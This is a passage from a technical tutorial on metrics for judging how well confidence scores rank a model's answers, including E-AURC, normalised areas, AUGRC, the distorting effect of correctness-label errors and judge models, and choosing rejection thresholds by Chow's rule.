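Gemma is the most accurate model without rejection, but Llama Instruct overtakes it at 50% coverage. Llama Base has the highest AUROC and the largest improvement, 26 percentage points, but it also had the most room to improve. Llama Instruct achieved a slightly larger share of its possible improvement. Cacioli argues that the improvement is less affected by accuracy because it compares each model with itself, but models still differ in how much they can improve.

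### Subtracting the oracle's area

The simplest correction to AURC is to subtract the area that an oracle ranking would get with the same answers. Geifman and colleagues, who derived the oracle formula given earlier, called the result the excess area, or E-AURC:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}} = \text{AUARC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUARC}$$

A lower excess area is better, and a perfect ranking gets 0 at any accuracy. The oracle AUARC is 0.823 for M1 and 0.990 for M2, which gives excess areas of 0.020 and 0.075, so M1 is better by this measure.

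The correction removes the effect of accuracy when a model ranks its answers perfectly, but not when its confidence carries no information. Galil and colleagues compare two models that each give all their answers the same confidence, one with 20% accuracy and the other with 80%. Neither ranks its answers, but the excess area is 0.318 for the first and 0.178 for the second, which favours the more accurate model.

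The oracle formula shows how this happens. Subtracting the random average, $a$, from the oracle's area, $a(1 - \ln a)$, gives the expected excess area of a random score:

$$-a \ln a$$

The excess area under random rejection is largest at about 37% accuracy, where it reaches 0.37, and falls to 0.049 at 95% accuracy. Score B from the ten-answer example, with an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.667, has an excess area of 0.101. Because a smaller excess area is better, a 95% accurate model that rejected answers at random would appear to rank its answers about twice as well as score B does.

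### Normalising between random and oracle

The random baseline can be built into the measure as well:

$$\text{normalised area} = \frac{\text{AUARC} - \text{AUARC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUARC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUARC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A random ranking now scores 0 on average and an oracle scores 1, regardless of the model's accuracy. M1 scores $0.303/0.323 = 0.94$ and M2 scores $0.015/0.090 = 0.17$.

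Versions of this measure are called the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) use it in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* because many outputs, such as translations and summaries, are scored for quality rather than marked right or wrong. To calculate AUROC for these outputs, a researcher would first have to choose a cut-off for acceptable quality, and Vashurin and colleagues point out that earlier papers chose it quite arbitrarily. PRR averages the quality scores directly, and its oracle sorts outputs from best to worst.

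Normalisation also makes it possible to compare tasks that differ in average quality. The probability of the whole output had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters, but only 0.26 for those longer than 210. A score based on agreement in meaning between several samples had a PRR of 0.64 for the short outputs and 0.63 for the long ones. The short and long outputs came from different mixtures of tasks, so length may not be the only cause of the drop in the first score.

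Some versions cap the rejection rate, since few operators would reject nearly everything. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* does this with a setting called `max_rejection`. At 0.5, the area covers only the half of the curve with the lowest rejection rates, which for ten answers means accepting six to ten of them. If the random and oracle areas use the same cap, M1's normalised area rises from 0.94 to 1.00, because the system rejects at most M1's four least confident answers, which are all wrong. M2's falls from 0.17 to −0.36, because its four least confident answers are all correct. A PRR is therefore hard to interpret unless its cap is reported.

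The normalised area still gives heavy weight to confident errors, which Traub and colleagues object to. It is also unstable for accurate models, because its denominator is close to $-a \ln a$, which is only 0.010 at 99% accuracy. If such a model makes ten errors on 1,000 questions, moving one error from the middle of the ranking to the top lowers AUARC by about 0.007 but the normalised area by 0.68, so one mislabelled answer could make an excellent confidence score look poor.

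### Counting undetected errors

Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalised risk divides the accepted errors by the number of *all* answers, not just the accepted ones. AUGRC averages generalised risk over every coverage, so it is the average share of questions on which an error gets through undetected. It has a simple formula:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot acc \cdot (1 - acc) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - acc)^2$$

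The formula comes from drawing two answers at random and using the second answer's confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first answer is wrong and its confidence is above the threshold. If the second answer is correct, this means that a wrong answer ranks above a correct one, which gives the term with AUROC. If the second answer is also wrong, the first is above the threshold half of the time, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - acc)^2$.

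Lower AUGRC is better, and it is $0.04 \times 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.135$ for M1 and $0.556 \times 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.055$ for M2. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC. AUARC lacks this property, which is why a model could have higher accuracy and AUROC than another on CIFAR-10 and still have a worse risk-coverage area.

AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking with a fixed trade-off between them, which may not suit the application. A model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has the same AUGRC, 0.036, as one with 85% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.81. When accuracies are far apart, the more accurate model can have the better AUGRC however well or badly each model ranks its answers. If M2 ranked its one error above all nine correct answers, its AUGRC would be 0.095, still better than the 0.125 that M1 would get with a perfect ranking.

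Galil and colleagues give an example where that preference would be a mistake. One model predicts stock movements with 95% accuracy but always reports the same confidence. Another is only 40% accurate but always gives its correct predictions higher confidence than its wrong ones. The more accurate model has a much lower, and therefore better, AUGRC (0.025 against 0.180). But an investor who can skip most trades would prefer the less accurate model, because the 40% of its predictions with the highest confidence are all correct.

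Normalising AUGRC between its random and oracle values removes accuracy from the formula, but what remains is

$$2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1$$

When there are no ties, this quantity equals the Goodman-Kruskal gamma correlation used in psychology. Fully correcting AUGRC for accuracy therefore leads back to AUROC and to the problem that different models make different errors.

The DenseNet example is a useful test of all these corrections because the altered model is certainly worse. The table applies the formulas to the accuracy, AUROC and AURC that Ding and colleagues report.

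| Measure | M1 | M2 | Original DenseNet | Altered DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.937 | 0.981 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.0044 | 0.0061 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| Normalised area | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.055 | 0.0039 | 0.0043 |

The original DenseNet scores better on AURC and AUGRC, while the altered one scores better on AUROC, E-AURC and the normalised area. The same split appears between M1 and M2. AURC and AUGRC are suited to choosing a whole system, since they include errors that a more accurate model would have avoided. The other three measure how well a confidence score ranks one model's answers, and a better value doesn't mean users will see fewer errors.

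Ranking methods by the alternative area, AUGRC, changed the top three on five of the six datasets in Traub and colleagues' benchmark. Some of those changes may have come from tuning, because they chose whether to use dropout, and the settings for the Deep Gamblers method, separately for each measure.

### Why a model falls short of the oracle

None of these numbers explains *why* a model falls short of a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot start from the gap at each coverage $c$, which is the oracle's selective accuracy minus the model's. Averaging this gap over all coverages gives E-AURC. They trace it to five sources:

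| Source | What it means | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input doesn't fully determine the label | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| Model limits | The model is less accurate than the best possible classifier | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | The score doesn't follow the true chance of being correct | Ensembles or a trained confidence estimator |
| Sampling error | The test set is finite | More evaluation data |
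| Shift and incomplete training | New data differ from the training data, or training stopped short of the best fit | Adapting the model to the new data |

Label noise can make a sound confidence score look useless. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and nothing in the questions shows which answers will be wrong. No confidence score could rank the answers better than chance, so AUROC would be 0.5 and the normalised area 0, even though the ranking error is 0. The oracle does better only because it ranks answers using the results. Two models tested on datasets with different amounts of noise therefore have different best achievable scores, and no correction for accuracy removes that difference.

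Rabanser and Papernot present the gap as at most the sum of the five sources, but their formula for model limits doesn't always work. It compares the chance that the model's answer is correct with the chance that the true label is 1. Suppose every input has a 30% chance of having label 1, and the model always answers 1. Both chances are 30%, so the term is zero, even though the model is wrong 70% of the time. At low coverage the gap is then 0.7, while the terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 0.3. The five sources are more useful as a list of possible causes than as an exact breakdown of the gap.

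Their experiments support most of the list. Larger networks had smaller gaps on two image datasets, and accuracy-coverage curves were lower for images on which human labellers disagreed more. The gap grew when the researchers corrupted the test images, and also when a cancer-detection model received images from a different hospital system.

Recalibration can't close the gap if it preserves the order of the confidence scores. Temperature scaling, the most common method, can change that order when there are more than two classes. It divides the raw class scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the top class leads a single rival by 1.0 on one question, and leads each of two rivals by 1.8 on another. With $T = 1$, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. With $T = 2$, they are 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses.

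The two research groups report different benefits from temperature scaling. Galil and colleagues found that it consistently and greatly improved AUROC on ImageNet. Rabanser and Papernot found on CIFAR-100 that it improved calibration but left the excess area largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced the area the most. Both results can be true because the datasets, models and measures differ. Temperature scaling takes little compute, so it is worth trying, but it only slightly changes the order of answers that were already close in confidence.

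### Comparing two models in practice

Both models should answer the same questions, and the same correctness function should label all the answers. The confidence scores should also come from the same method. If one model's scores are token probabilities and the other's are stated confidence, a difference in results could come from the models or the methods. If an operator would use a different method for each model in practice, evaluators should describe the comparison as one between two complete systems.

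The report should give each model's accuracy, number of errors and AUROC, and plot both accuracy-rejection curves on the same axes. For M1 and M2, this would show both that M1 ranks its answers better and that M2 is at least as accurate at every coverage, whereas a single corrected number would hide one of those facts.

To compare two models that differ in accuracy, we can compute AUROC on only the questions that both get right or both get wrong. Both confidence scores are then evaluated on the same classification problem, which avoids Ashukha and colleagues' objection. Suppose the models have accuracies of 80% and 83% on 1,000 questions, with both right on 770 and both wrong on 140. If one model's lead in AUROC disappears on those 910 questions, the lead came from the other 90, which only one model got wrong. This check doesn't replace the full AUROC, because the questions both models get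 wrong are often unusually hard or mislabeled.

The intervals should come from resampling *questions*, keeping both models' results together:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test set, allowing repeats.
2. For every question drawn, take both models' answers, correctness labels and confidence scores.
3. Calculate accuracy, AUROC and AUARC for each model, and subtract one model's values from the other's.
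4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Pairing can narrow the interval considerably. In the example, treating the two accuracies as independent gives a 95% interval for the 3-point difference of −0.4 to 6.4 points. The paired interval is 1.1 to 4.9 points, because only the 90 questions on which the models differ contribute to the difference. Pairing usually narrows the interval for AUROC less if the models make different errors.

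If the questions come in groups, such as several about one document, the procedure should draw whole groups. The procedure also treats each model's answers as fixed, so each model needs several runs if its answers vary from run to run or if the comparison is between training methods. Traub and colleagues averaged each measure over five training runs on most datasets before ranking the methods.

They also applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a significance test, to the results from 500 resamples and corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is good practice when a study compares many models, but the test can make small differences look too certain. The resamples all come from one test set, so they aren't independent evidence, and drawing more of them can make almost any difference significant. The interval from the last step doesn't have this problem, because more resamples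 only estimate its ends more precisely.

With a very large test set, researchers can detect real differences between models that are too small to matter. Servajean and Servajean used 0.05 as the threshold for a practically important difference in AUROC. The right threshold depends on how the models will be used, but researchers should choose it before they see which model is ahead.

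## How errors in the correctness labels distort both measures

Free text has no automatic truth label, so AUROC and AUARC both depend on a correctness function to mark each answer right or wrong. If that function makes mistakes, a confidence score can look better or worse than it is.

### Word overlap, embeddings and judge models

The simplest correctness functions count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives the recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The evaluator counts answers that score above a chosen cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5, as correct.

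An F1 cut-off can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has an F1 of 0.29, so a cut-off of 0.3 marks it wrong. If the reference is "Neil Armstrong", the answer "Louis Armstrong" has an F1 of 0.5 and is marked correct.

Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn both texts into vectors, then compares the vectors. It can match some paraphrases but still needs a cut-off. A judge model is a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

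*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. The most common source of correctness labels was a judge model (26 papers), followed by word overlap (19). Only six papers used human labels. Of the 61 that used automated labels, 14 checked them against human judgements.

The cut-off for counting an answer as correct can by itself change which confidence score looks best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested several scores on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to trivia questions, using ROUGE-L labels. The probability of the answer had the lowest AUROC when the cut-off was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8. They report that AUARC has the same problem.

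Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*) found that a widely used implementation of BLEU, another overlap measure, returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have only one or two words, so even a perfect answer gets zero.

### Random mislabelling

The simplest case is mislabelling that has nothing to do with the confidence score. Let $r$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong, and $s$ the share of answers labelled wrong that are really correct. AUROC compares pairs with one answer from each group, and there are three possibilities for each pair:

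- Both labels are right, with probability $(1-r)(1-s)$. The answer labelled correct ranks higher with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability $rs$. The answer labelled correct ranks higher with a probability of one minus the true AUROC.
- One label is wrong, so both answers are really correct or both are really wrong. Either is equally likely to rank higher.

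Adding these up gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC} - 0.5)(1 - r - s)$$

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, its confidence score has a true AUROC of 0.90, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Then 45 correct answers are labelled wrong, and five wrong answers are labelled correct. Of the 860 answers labelled correct, five are wrong, so $r$ is 0.006. Of the 140 labelled wrong, 45 are correct, so $s$ is 0.321. The measured AUROC is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.673$, or about 0.77. A few wrong labels lower the AUROC this much because the model gets few questions wrong, so mislabelled correct answers make up almost a third of the answers labelled wrong.

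Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, $(1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$, where $p$ is the share of labels that are wrong. It matches the formula above when right and wrong answers are equally common. In this example it gives 0.86, which greatly understates how much the label errors lower AUROC.

Label errors lower AUROC more for better confidence scores. The same labels would lower a true AUROC of 0.60 by only 0.03, compared with 0.13 for a true AUROC of 0.90. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) makes the same point for balanced data, where random errors in 10% of the labels would reduce a perfect AUROC to 0.90.

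The effect on AUARC is smaller. If a set of accepted answers has accuracy $a$, its measured accuracy is $a(1-p) + (1-a)p$ on average. AUARC averages these accuracies over all rejection rates, so

$$\text{measured AUARC} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUARC} + p$$

With 5% of the correctness labels wrong, a true AUARC of 0.97 is measured as 0.923. The random-rejection baseline also falls, from 0.90 to 0.86, so AUARC's margin over it shrinks by only a tenth, while AUROC's margin over chance shrinks by a third. AUARC loses this advantage when it is normalised between its random and oracle values, because the wrong labels lower the model's measured accuracy, which widens the gap between those values. The normalised area falls from 0.74 to 0.49.

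Random mislabelling doesn't change the expected ranking of several confidence scores for the same answers, as long as $r + s$ is below 1. The ranking can still change on a particular test set, because the differences between scores shrink and chance matters more. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) saw this in *MCQA-Eval* when they added simulated noise to correctness scores.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because $r$ and $s$ depend on accuracy. Suppose a second model is right half of the time and its score has a true AUROC of 0.85. With 5% of labels wrong, its measured AUROC is 0.815, which is higher than the first model's measured 0.77, even though the first model's true AUROC is higher.

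### Mislabelling that tracks confidence

Mislabelling that is related to confidence can raise or lower the measures. For example, if the only label errors in the same 1,000 answers are 45 correct answers labelled as wrong, the true AUROC is still 0.90, but the measured AUROC depends on which 45 they are.

| Correct answers labelled wrong | Measured AUROC | Fall in AUARC |
|---|---|---|
| 45 at random | 0.78 | 0.05 |
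| The 45 most confident | 0.62 | about 0.18 |
| The 45 least confident | at least 0.93 | less than 0.01 |

In the second row, the labels mark the model's most confident correct answers as wrong, and errors at high confidence lower AUARC the most. In the third, the confidence score is rated too highly because it appears to detect errors that are actually correct answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also have a formula for biased labels, but it would give a value between 0.77 and 0.81 for every row. The formula assumes that when one of the two labels in a pair is wrong, either answer is equally likely to rank higher, which doesn't hold when mislabelling depends on confidence.

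This kind of mislabelling occurs when some feature of an answer affects both its confidence score and its label. Santilli and colleagues give the possible example of rare words, which can make a model less confident and also make an answer less likely to share words with the reference.

### How answer length distorts the results

Answer length is the best-documented feature that affects both the confidence score and the correctness label. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with each extra token. The ROUGE-L F1 score used to label answers also tends to fall as an answer gets longer. A correct but wordy answer therefore tends to get both low confidence and the label "wrong", and this false agreement tends to raise AUROC.

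Santilli and colleagues measured the effect with seven correctness functions, eight confidence methods, four models and four question-answering datasets. Four people checked each of 450 answers. An answer's probability had a rank correlation of −0.9 with its length in tokens. Labels from ROUGE-L's F1 had a correlation with length of between −0.5 and −0.7, depending on the cut-off, while labels from a judge model had a correlation of about zero.

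Length alone therefore did well as a confidence score under the wrong labels. It competed with real confidence methods when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when they came from judge models.

In the human checks, the prompted judge agreed with people much more closely than ROUGE-L did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 to 0.85 between the prompted judge and the people, nearly as high as among the people themselves. For ROUGE-L's F1, it was about 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3 and zero with a cut-off of 0.5, the value several earlier papers had used. ROUGE-L did badly partly because the models had to answer in complete sentences while the references were short, so the same cut-offs might work better for short answers.

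Bias in the correctness labels can also get into a confidence score through its training data. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels and another on labels from a judge. The first probe's confidence had a correlation of −0.7 with response length, and the second's had none.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much published results can depend on the labels. For Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity, a length-adjusted form of token probability, was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, which put it ahead of perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, however, both methods did better with GPT-4o mini's labels.

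Answer length can still help predict correctness. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the average of several judges and still found length among the three best methods in 31% of their question-answering tests. They suggest that a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which may have limited this effect. Reporting the AUROC of length alone, using human-checked labels, would show whether a more elaborate score improves on length.

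### Choosing labels that favour a method

Researchers can choose among many correctness functions, so they can choose one that makes their method look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this could help by picking the most favourable function for each method. The table shows how often some of the methods reached the top three.

| Method | Average of judges | Most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
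| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

This doesn't require bad faith. A researcher who copies the correctness function from an earlier paper can get the same advantage by accident.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judge models with different prompts, calculating AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

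Averaging four judges drawn independently at random from a fixed pool automatically halves the standard deviation, so the halving is less impressive than it sounds. The calculation can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

Averaging the AUROCs from several judges also leaves the pull toward 0.5 in place. Suppose three judges each mislabel 5% of answers at random and independently. In the earlier example, each judge's labels give an AUROC of about 0.77, so the average is also about 0.77. If the judges instead vote on each label, the majority is wrong on 0.7% of answers and the AUROC is about 0.87. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the gain from voting would be smaller. Liu and colleagues warn that discarding answers on which judges disagree can make the remaining sample unrepresentative.

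### Judge models have biases too

Judge models are usually better than word overlap, but they can be inconsistent and biased. Liu and colleagues show cases in which two judges label the same answer differently, and in which one judge gives a different verdict when run again. They also cite evidence that models rate their own answers and longer answers more highly. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and helps produce the confidence scores, its errors may affect both the labels and the scores and inflate the AUROC.

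Ilia and Aziz tested how well a correctness function's agreement with people predicts its effect on AUROC. They collected human labels for answers from four small models, on 100 questions per model-dataset pair, and evaluated seven confidence scores first with these labels and then with automated ones. Correctness functions that agreed with people about equally well could produce quite different rankings of the confidence scores.

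The best confidence scores usually lost the most AUROC when correctness functions replaced human labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and averaged 0.81 with correctness functions that agreed well with people. The formula for random mislabelling predicts some of this drop. Some may also be due to chance, since the highest of seven scores on 100 answers was probably inflated by luck.

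Neither explanation fits the worst cases well. On ambiguous questions, the AUROC of P(True) for the same model fell from 0.79 to an average of 0.42 when the least accurate correctness functions labelled the answers. Random mislabelling wouldn't push AUROC below 0.5 unless the labels were worse than chance.

Ilia and Aziz conclude that checking a judge's accuracy isn't enough. An evaluator should also compute AUROC on the same answers with human labels and with the judge's labels, and check whether both rank the confidence scores in the same order. The result may not hold for a different model, dataset or set of confidence scores.

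### Ways to get better labels

On some tasks, a program can check answers exactly, for example by running unit tests on code or checking whether a text meets stated constraints. Amit and colleagues built the SALT benchmark from generated tasks with only one correct output, such as multiplying matrices. But a confidence score that works well on these tasks may not work well elsewhere. The ranking of confidence scores on SALT agreed much better with their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, than with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

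Exact checking also depends on the reference answer being correct. *SALUS* (2026) used AI agents to look for annotation errors in two benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, then corrected the counts using 200 manually checked tasks from each. It estimates that about 37% of tasks in a recent version of BIRD and 27% of those in Spider contain errors.

Multiple-choice datasets can supply correctness labels for methods designed for free text. Liu and colleagues insert each option into the prompt as if the model had written it, then calculate the model's confidence in that option. For the question "Climate is generally described in terms of what?", the options include "sand" and "local weather conditions", and the dataset already includes the correct answer.

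However, the model might never have written these options. A probe trained on the model's own answers may do worse on them, and the method doesn't work for uncertainty scores that describe the question as a whole. The method also makes AUARC hard to interpret, because with eight options per question, one answer in eight is correct by design, regardless of the model's ability.

For ordinary free-text answers, the most useful addition to judge models is a human-checked sample, which should concentrate on answers labelled wrong, starting with the most confident. In the example with 5% of labels incorrect, checking all 140 answers labelled wrong would find 45 of the 50 incorrect labels, and correcting them would raise the measured AUROC from 0.77 to 0.90. Checking 140 answers at random would find only about seven.

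The other five mistakes are wrong answers labelled correct. To find them, people should also check the answers labelled correct that have the highest confidence under each score being compared, plus a random sample of the rest.

An evaluator who uses this sample to estimate error rates has to weight it. If people check every confident error but only one in ten of the other answers, each of those others has to count ten times. With the resulting estimates of $r$ and $s$, the formula for random mislabelling can run in reverse:

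$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5}{1 - r - s}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects accuracy in a similar way, using a judge's error rates on human-labelled answers. For AUROC, the correction is valid only if mislabelling is unrelated to confidence. Researchers can test this by checking whether the human-labelled answers that the judge mislabelled have unusually high or low confidence scores.

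Each model also needs its own error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of rates for two models can make the worse one appear better, with high apparent certainty. Human labels contain errors too, as the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images showed, so a second person should check at least the confident errors that decide the result.

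## Choosing a threshold from the curve

AUROC and AUARC average over many thresholds, but a deployed system uses one threshold at a time. That threshold, with the coverage and selective accuracy it produces, is the system's operating point. An operator can choose the threshold by setting the accuracy the system must reach, by limiting the share of answers it may reject, or by deciding how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

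### Fixing the accuracy or the rejection rate

To reach a required accuracy, the operator looks for the lowest rejection rate at which the accuracy-rejection curve is at least that high. If the rejection rate is limited instead, perhaps because reviewers can handle only so many cases, the operator looks for the highest accuracy within the limit. For the ten-answer example, the results are:

| Requirement | Score A | Score B |
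|---|---|---|
| At least 80% accuracy | Reject 20% | Reject 40% |
| At least 85% accuracy | Reject 20% | Reject 60% |
| At least 90% accuracy | Impossible | Reject 60% |
| Reject at most 20% | 87.5% accuracy | 70% accuracy, rejecting nothing |
| Reject at most 60% | 87.5% accuracy, rejecting 20% | 100% accuracy |

Score A is the better choice in three of the table's five rows, even though its AUARC is lower than score B's (0.676 against 0.834). An operator needs the whole curve because rejecting the full 20% under score B would lower accuracy.

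Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that these two approaches and the older one based on costs all lead to the same kind of strategy. The system accepts an answer if its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it if the loss is above. If the loss equals the threshold, the system may have to accept some answers at random, as under the random-order rule for tied scores.

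The three approaches differ only in how they set the threshold. If the operator knows the penalty for a rejection, the threshold equals that penalty. If the operator instead has to meet a required accuracy or coverage, the threshold also depends on how risk varies across the questions, so the operator has to estimate it from data.

### Putting a price on rejection

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1, rejecting any answer has a loss of $g$, and accepting a correct answer has no loss. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, the expected loss is $p$ for accepting it and $g$ for rejecting it. Chow's rule is therefore to accept when $p \le g$. If an error costs $50 and a rejection costs $5, then $g$ is 0.1 and the system should accept answers that are at least 90% likely to be correct.

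On a test set, the average cost per case is

$$\text{cost} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk} + g \times \text{rejection rate}$$

The first term is the generalised risk that AUGRC averages.

With $g = 0.3$, the best threshold for score A accepts eight answers, one of them wrong, and rejects two, which gives a loss of $(1 + 2 \times 0.3)/10 = 0.16$ per case. The best threshold for score B accepts the four correct answers at the top and rejects six, which gives a loss of $6 \times 0.3/10 = 0.18$ per case. Score A has the lower loss, despite its much lower AUARC.

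With $g = 0.1$, the order reverses and score B does better. Under score A, accepting eight answers would give a loss of 0.12, so rejecting everything is better, with a loss of 0.10. Under score B, the best choice is still to accept the top four answers, which gives a loss of 0.06.

| Cost of a rejection ($g$) | Lowest cost, score A | Lowest cost, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 (reject all) | 0.03 |
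| 0.10 | 0.10 (reject all) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Score B is better when a rejection is less than a quarter as bad as an error, and score A is better when it is worse than that. An operator who knows only that rejections are "fairly bad" could still choose between the two scores.

Chow's rule applies $g$ to the chance that each individual answer is wrong, whereas selective risk is an average over the accepted answers. Answers near the threshold are usually riskier than that average, so using $g$ as a limit on selective risk can accept too many answers. With $g = 0.3$, a 30% limit would let the system accept all ten answers under score B, for a loss of 0.30 instead of 0.18.

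An operator can apply Chow's rule in two ways. If the confidence values are calibrated, the threshold is $1 - g$. If they aren't, the operator can calculate the loss at every threshold on a set of labelled answers and choose the threshold with the lowest loss. The second method works with any score that ranks answers well, but it needs labelled answers from the application.

The three approaches can give different results when a score ranks answers imperfectly. Under score B, requiring 80% accuracy means accepting six answers, but no value of $g$ makes the total loss strictly lowest at six. The error rate is one half for the fifth and sixth answers and also for the last four, so if accepting the pair is worthwhile, accepting the rest is too. Franc and colleagues' result assumes that the system knows each answer's true expected loss, or at least ranks answers by it.

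### The costs behind AUROC

Evaluators often don't know $g$, which is one reason to average over thresholds. But averaging also involves assumptions about costs. Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC's assumptions differ between classifiers.

Hand's argument is about two-class classifiers, but it also applies to separating correct answers from wrong ones. Each severity ratio (how bad one kind of error is relative to the other) has a best threshold, so choosing how often to use each threshold amounts to choosing how likely each severity ratio is. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to the average loss at the best thresholds if we draw those thresholds from the classifier's own scores. AUROC therefore weights the severity ratios differently for classifiers with different scores.

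Hand's method first removes any dents in the ROC curve. For score A, this puts the first eight of the ten answers in one group, with one error, and the last two, both wrong, in another. The implied rejection cost is then 0.125 with a weight of 80% and 1 with a weight of 20%. For score B, it is 0 with a weight of 40% and 0.5 with a weight of 60%. But the cost of a rejection depends on the application and should be the same whichever score we use. Hand compares using AUROC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

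Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. The default distribution gives most weight to moderate cost ratios and little to extreme ones, but Hand recommends that researchers use their own distribution if they have one.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that people always choose the best threshold. They instead pick a case at random and use its score as the threshold, then draw the cost ratio separately, with every value equally likely. If both classes have equal weight, the expected loss is

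$$\frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

This relation is the same for every classifier, so AUROC is a consistent measure of expected loss under these assumptions. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold often misclassifies some examples. Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand's objection never applied to AUROC as a measure of ranking.

Both results are mathematically sound, but they assume different operators. Hand's operator knows the costs and always finds the best threshold. In Flach and colleagues' version, the threshold doesn't depend on the costs. Most real operators are in between, with a rough idea of the costs and a limited sample for choosing the threshold. The reply shows that AUROC can be a consistent summary of performance, but not that it is a good guide for someone who chooses the threshold according to costs.

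The H measure is also partly arbitrary. Flach and colleagues show that its default weights are no better justified than equal weights, and that it is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended choosing the threshold by a method that fits what is known about the conditions of use, then comparing expected losses.

AUARC also draws its thresholds from the model's scores, since weighting every coverage equally is the same as using a randomly chosen answer's score as the threshold. Franc and colleagues describe AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. This suits an operator who sets a rejection budget but doesn't yet know its size better than one with known costs, for whom the best coverage depends on the score.

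### Averaging over stated costs

Estienne and colleagues propose a family of measures, ECUAS, that make the assumed costs explicit. For each value of $g$, they apply Chow's rule to the model's stated probabilities and record the cost. They average these costs with weights proportional to $g^{n-1}$, where the evaluator chooses $n$. Setting $n = 1$ weights all values of $g$ equally, while $n = 0$ gives more weight to low values, which suits applications where an error is much worse than a rejection. As $n$ grows, the measure approaches the plain error rate.

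For open-ended questions, the formulas are short. Let $u$ be one minus the model's confidence in its answer.

| | Cost of a correct answer | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECUAS$_0$ | $u$ | $u - \ln u$ |
| ECUAS$_1$ | $u^2$ | $1 + (1-u)^2$ |

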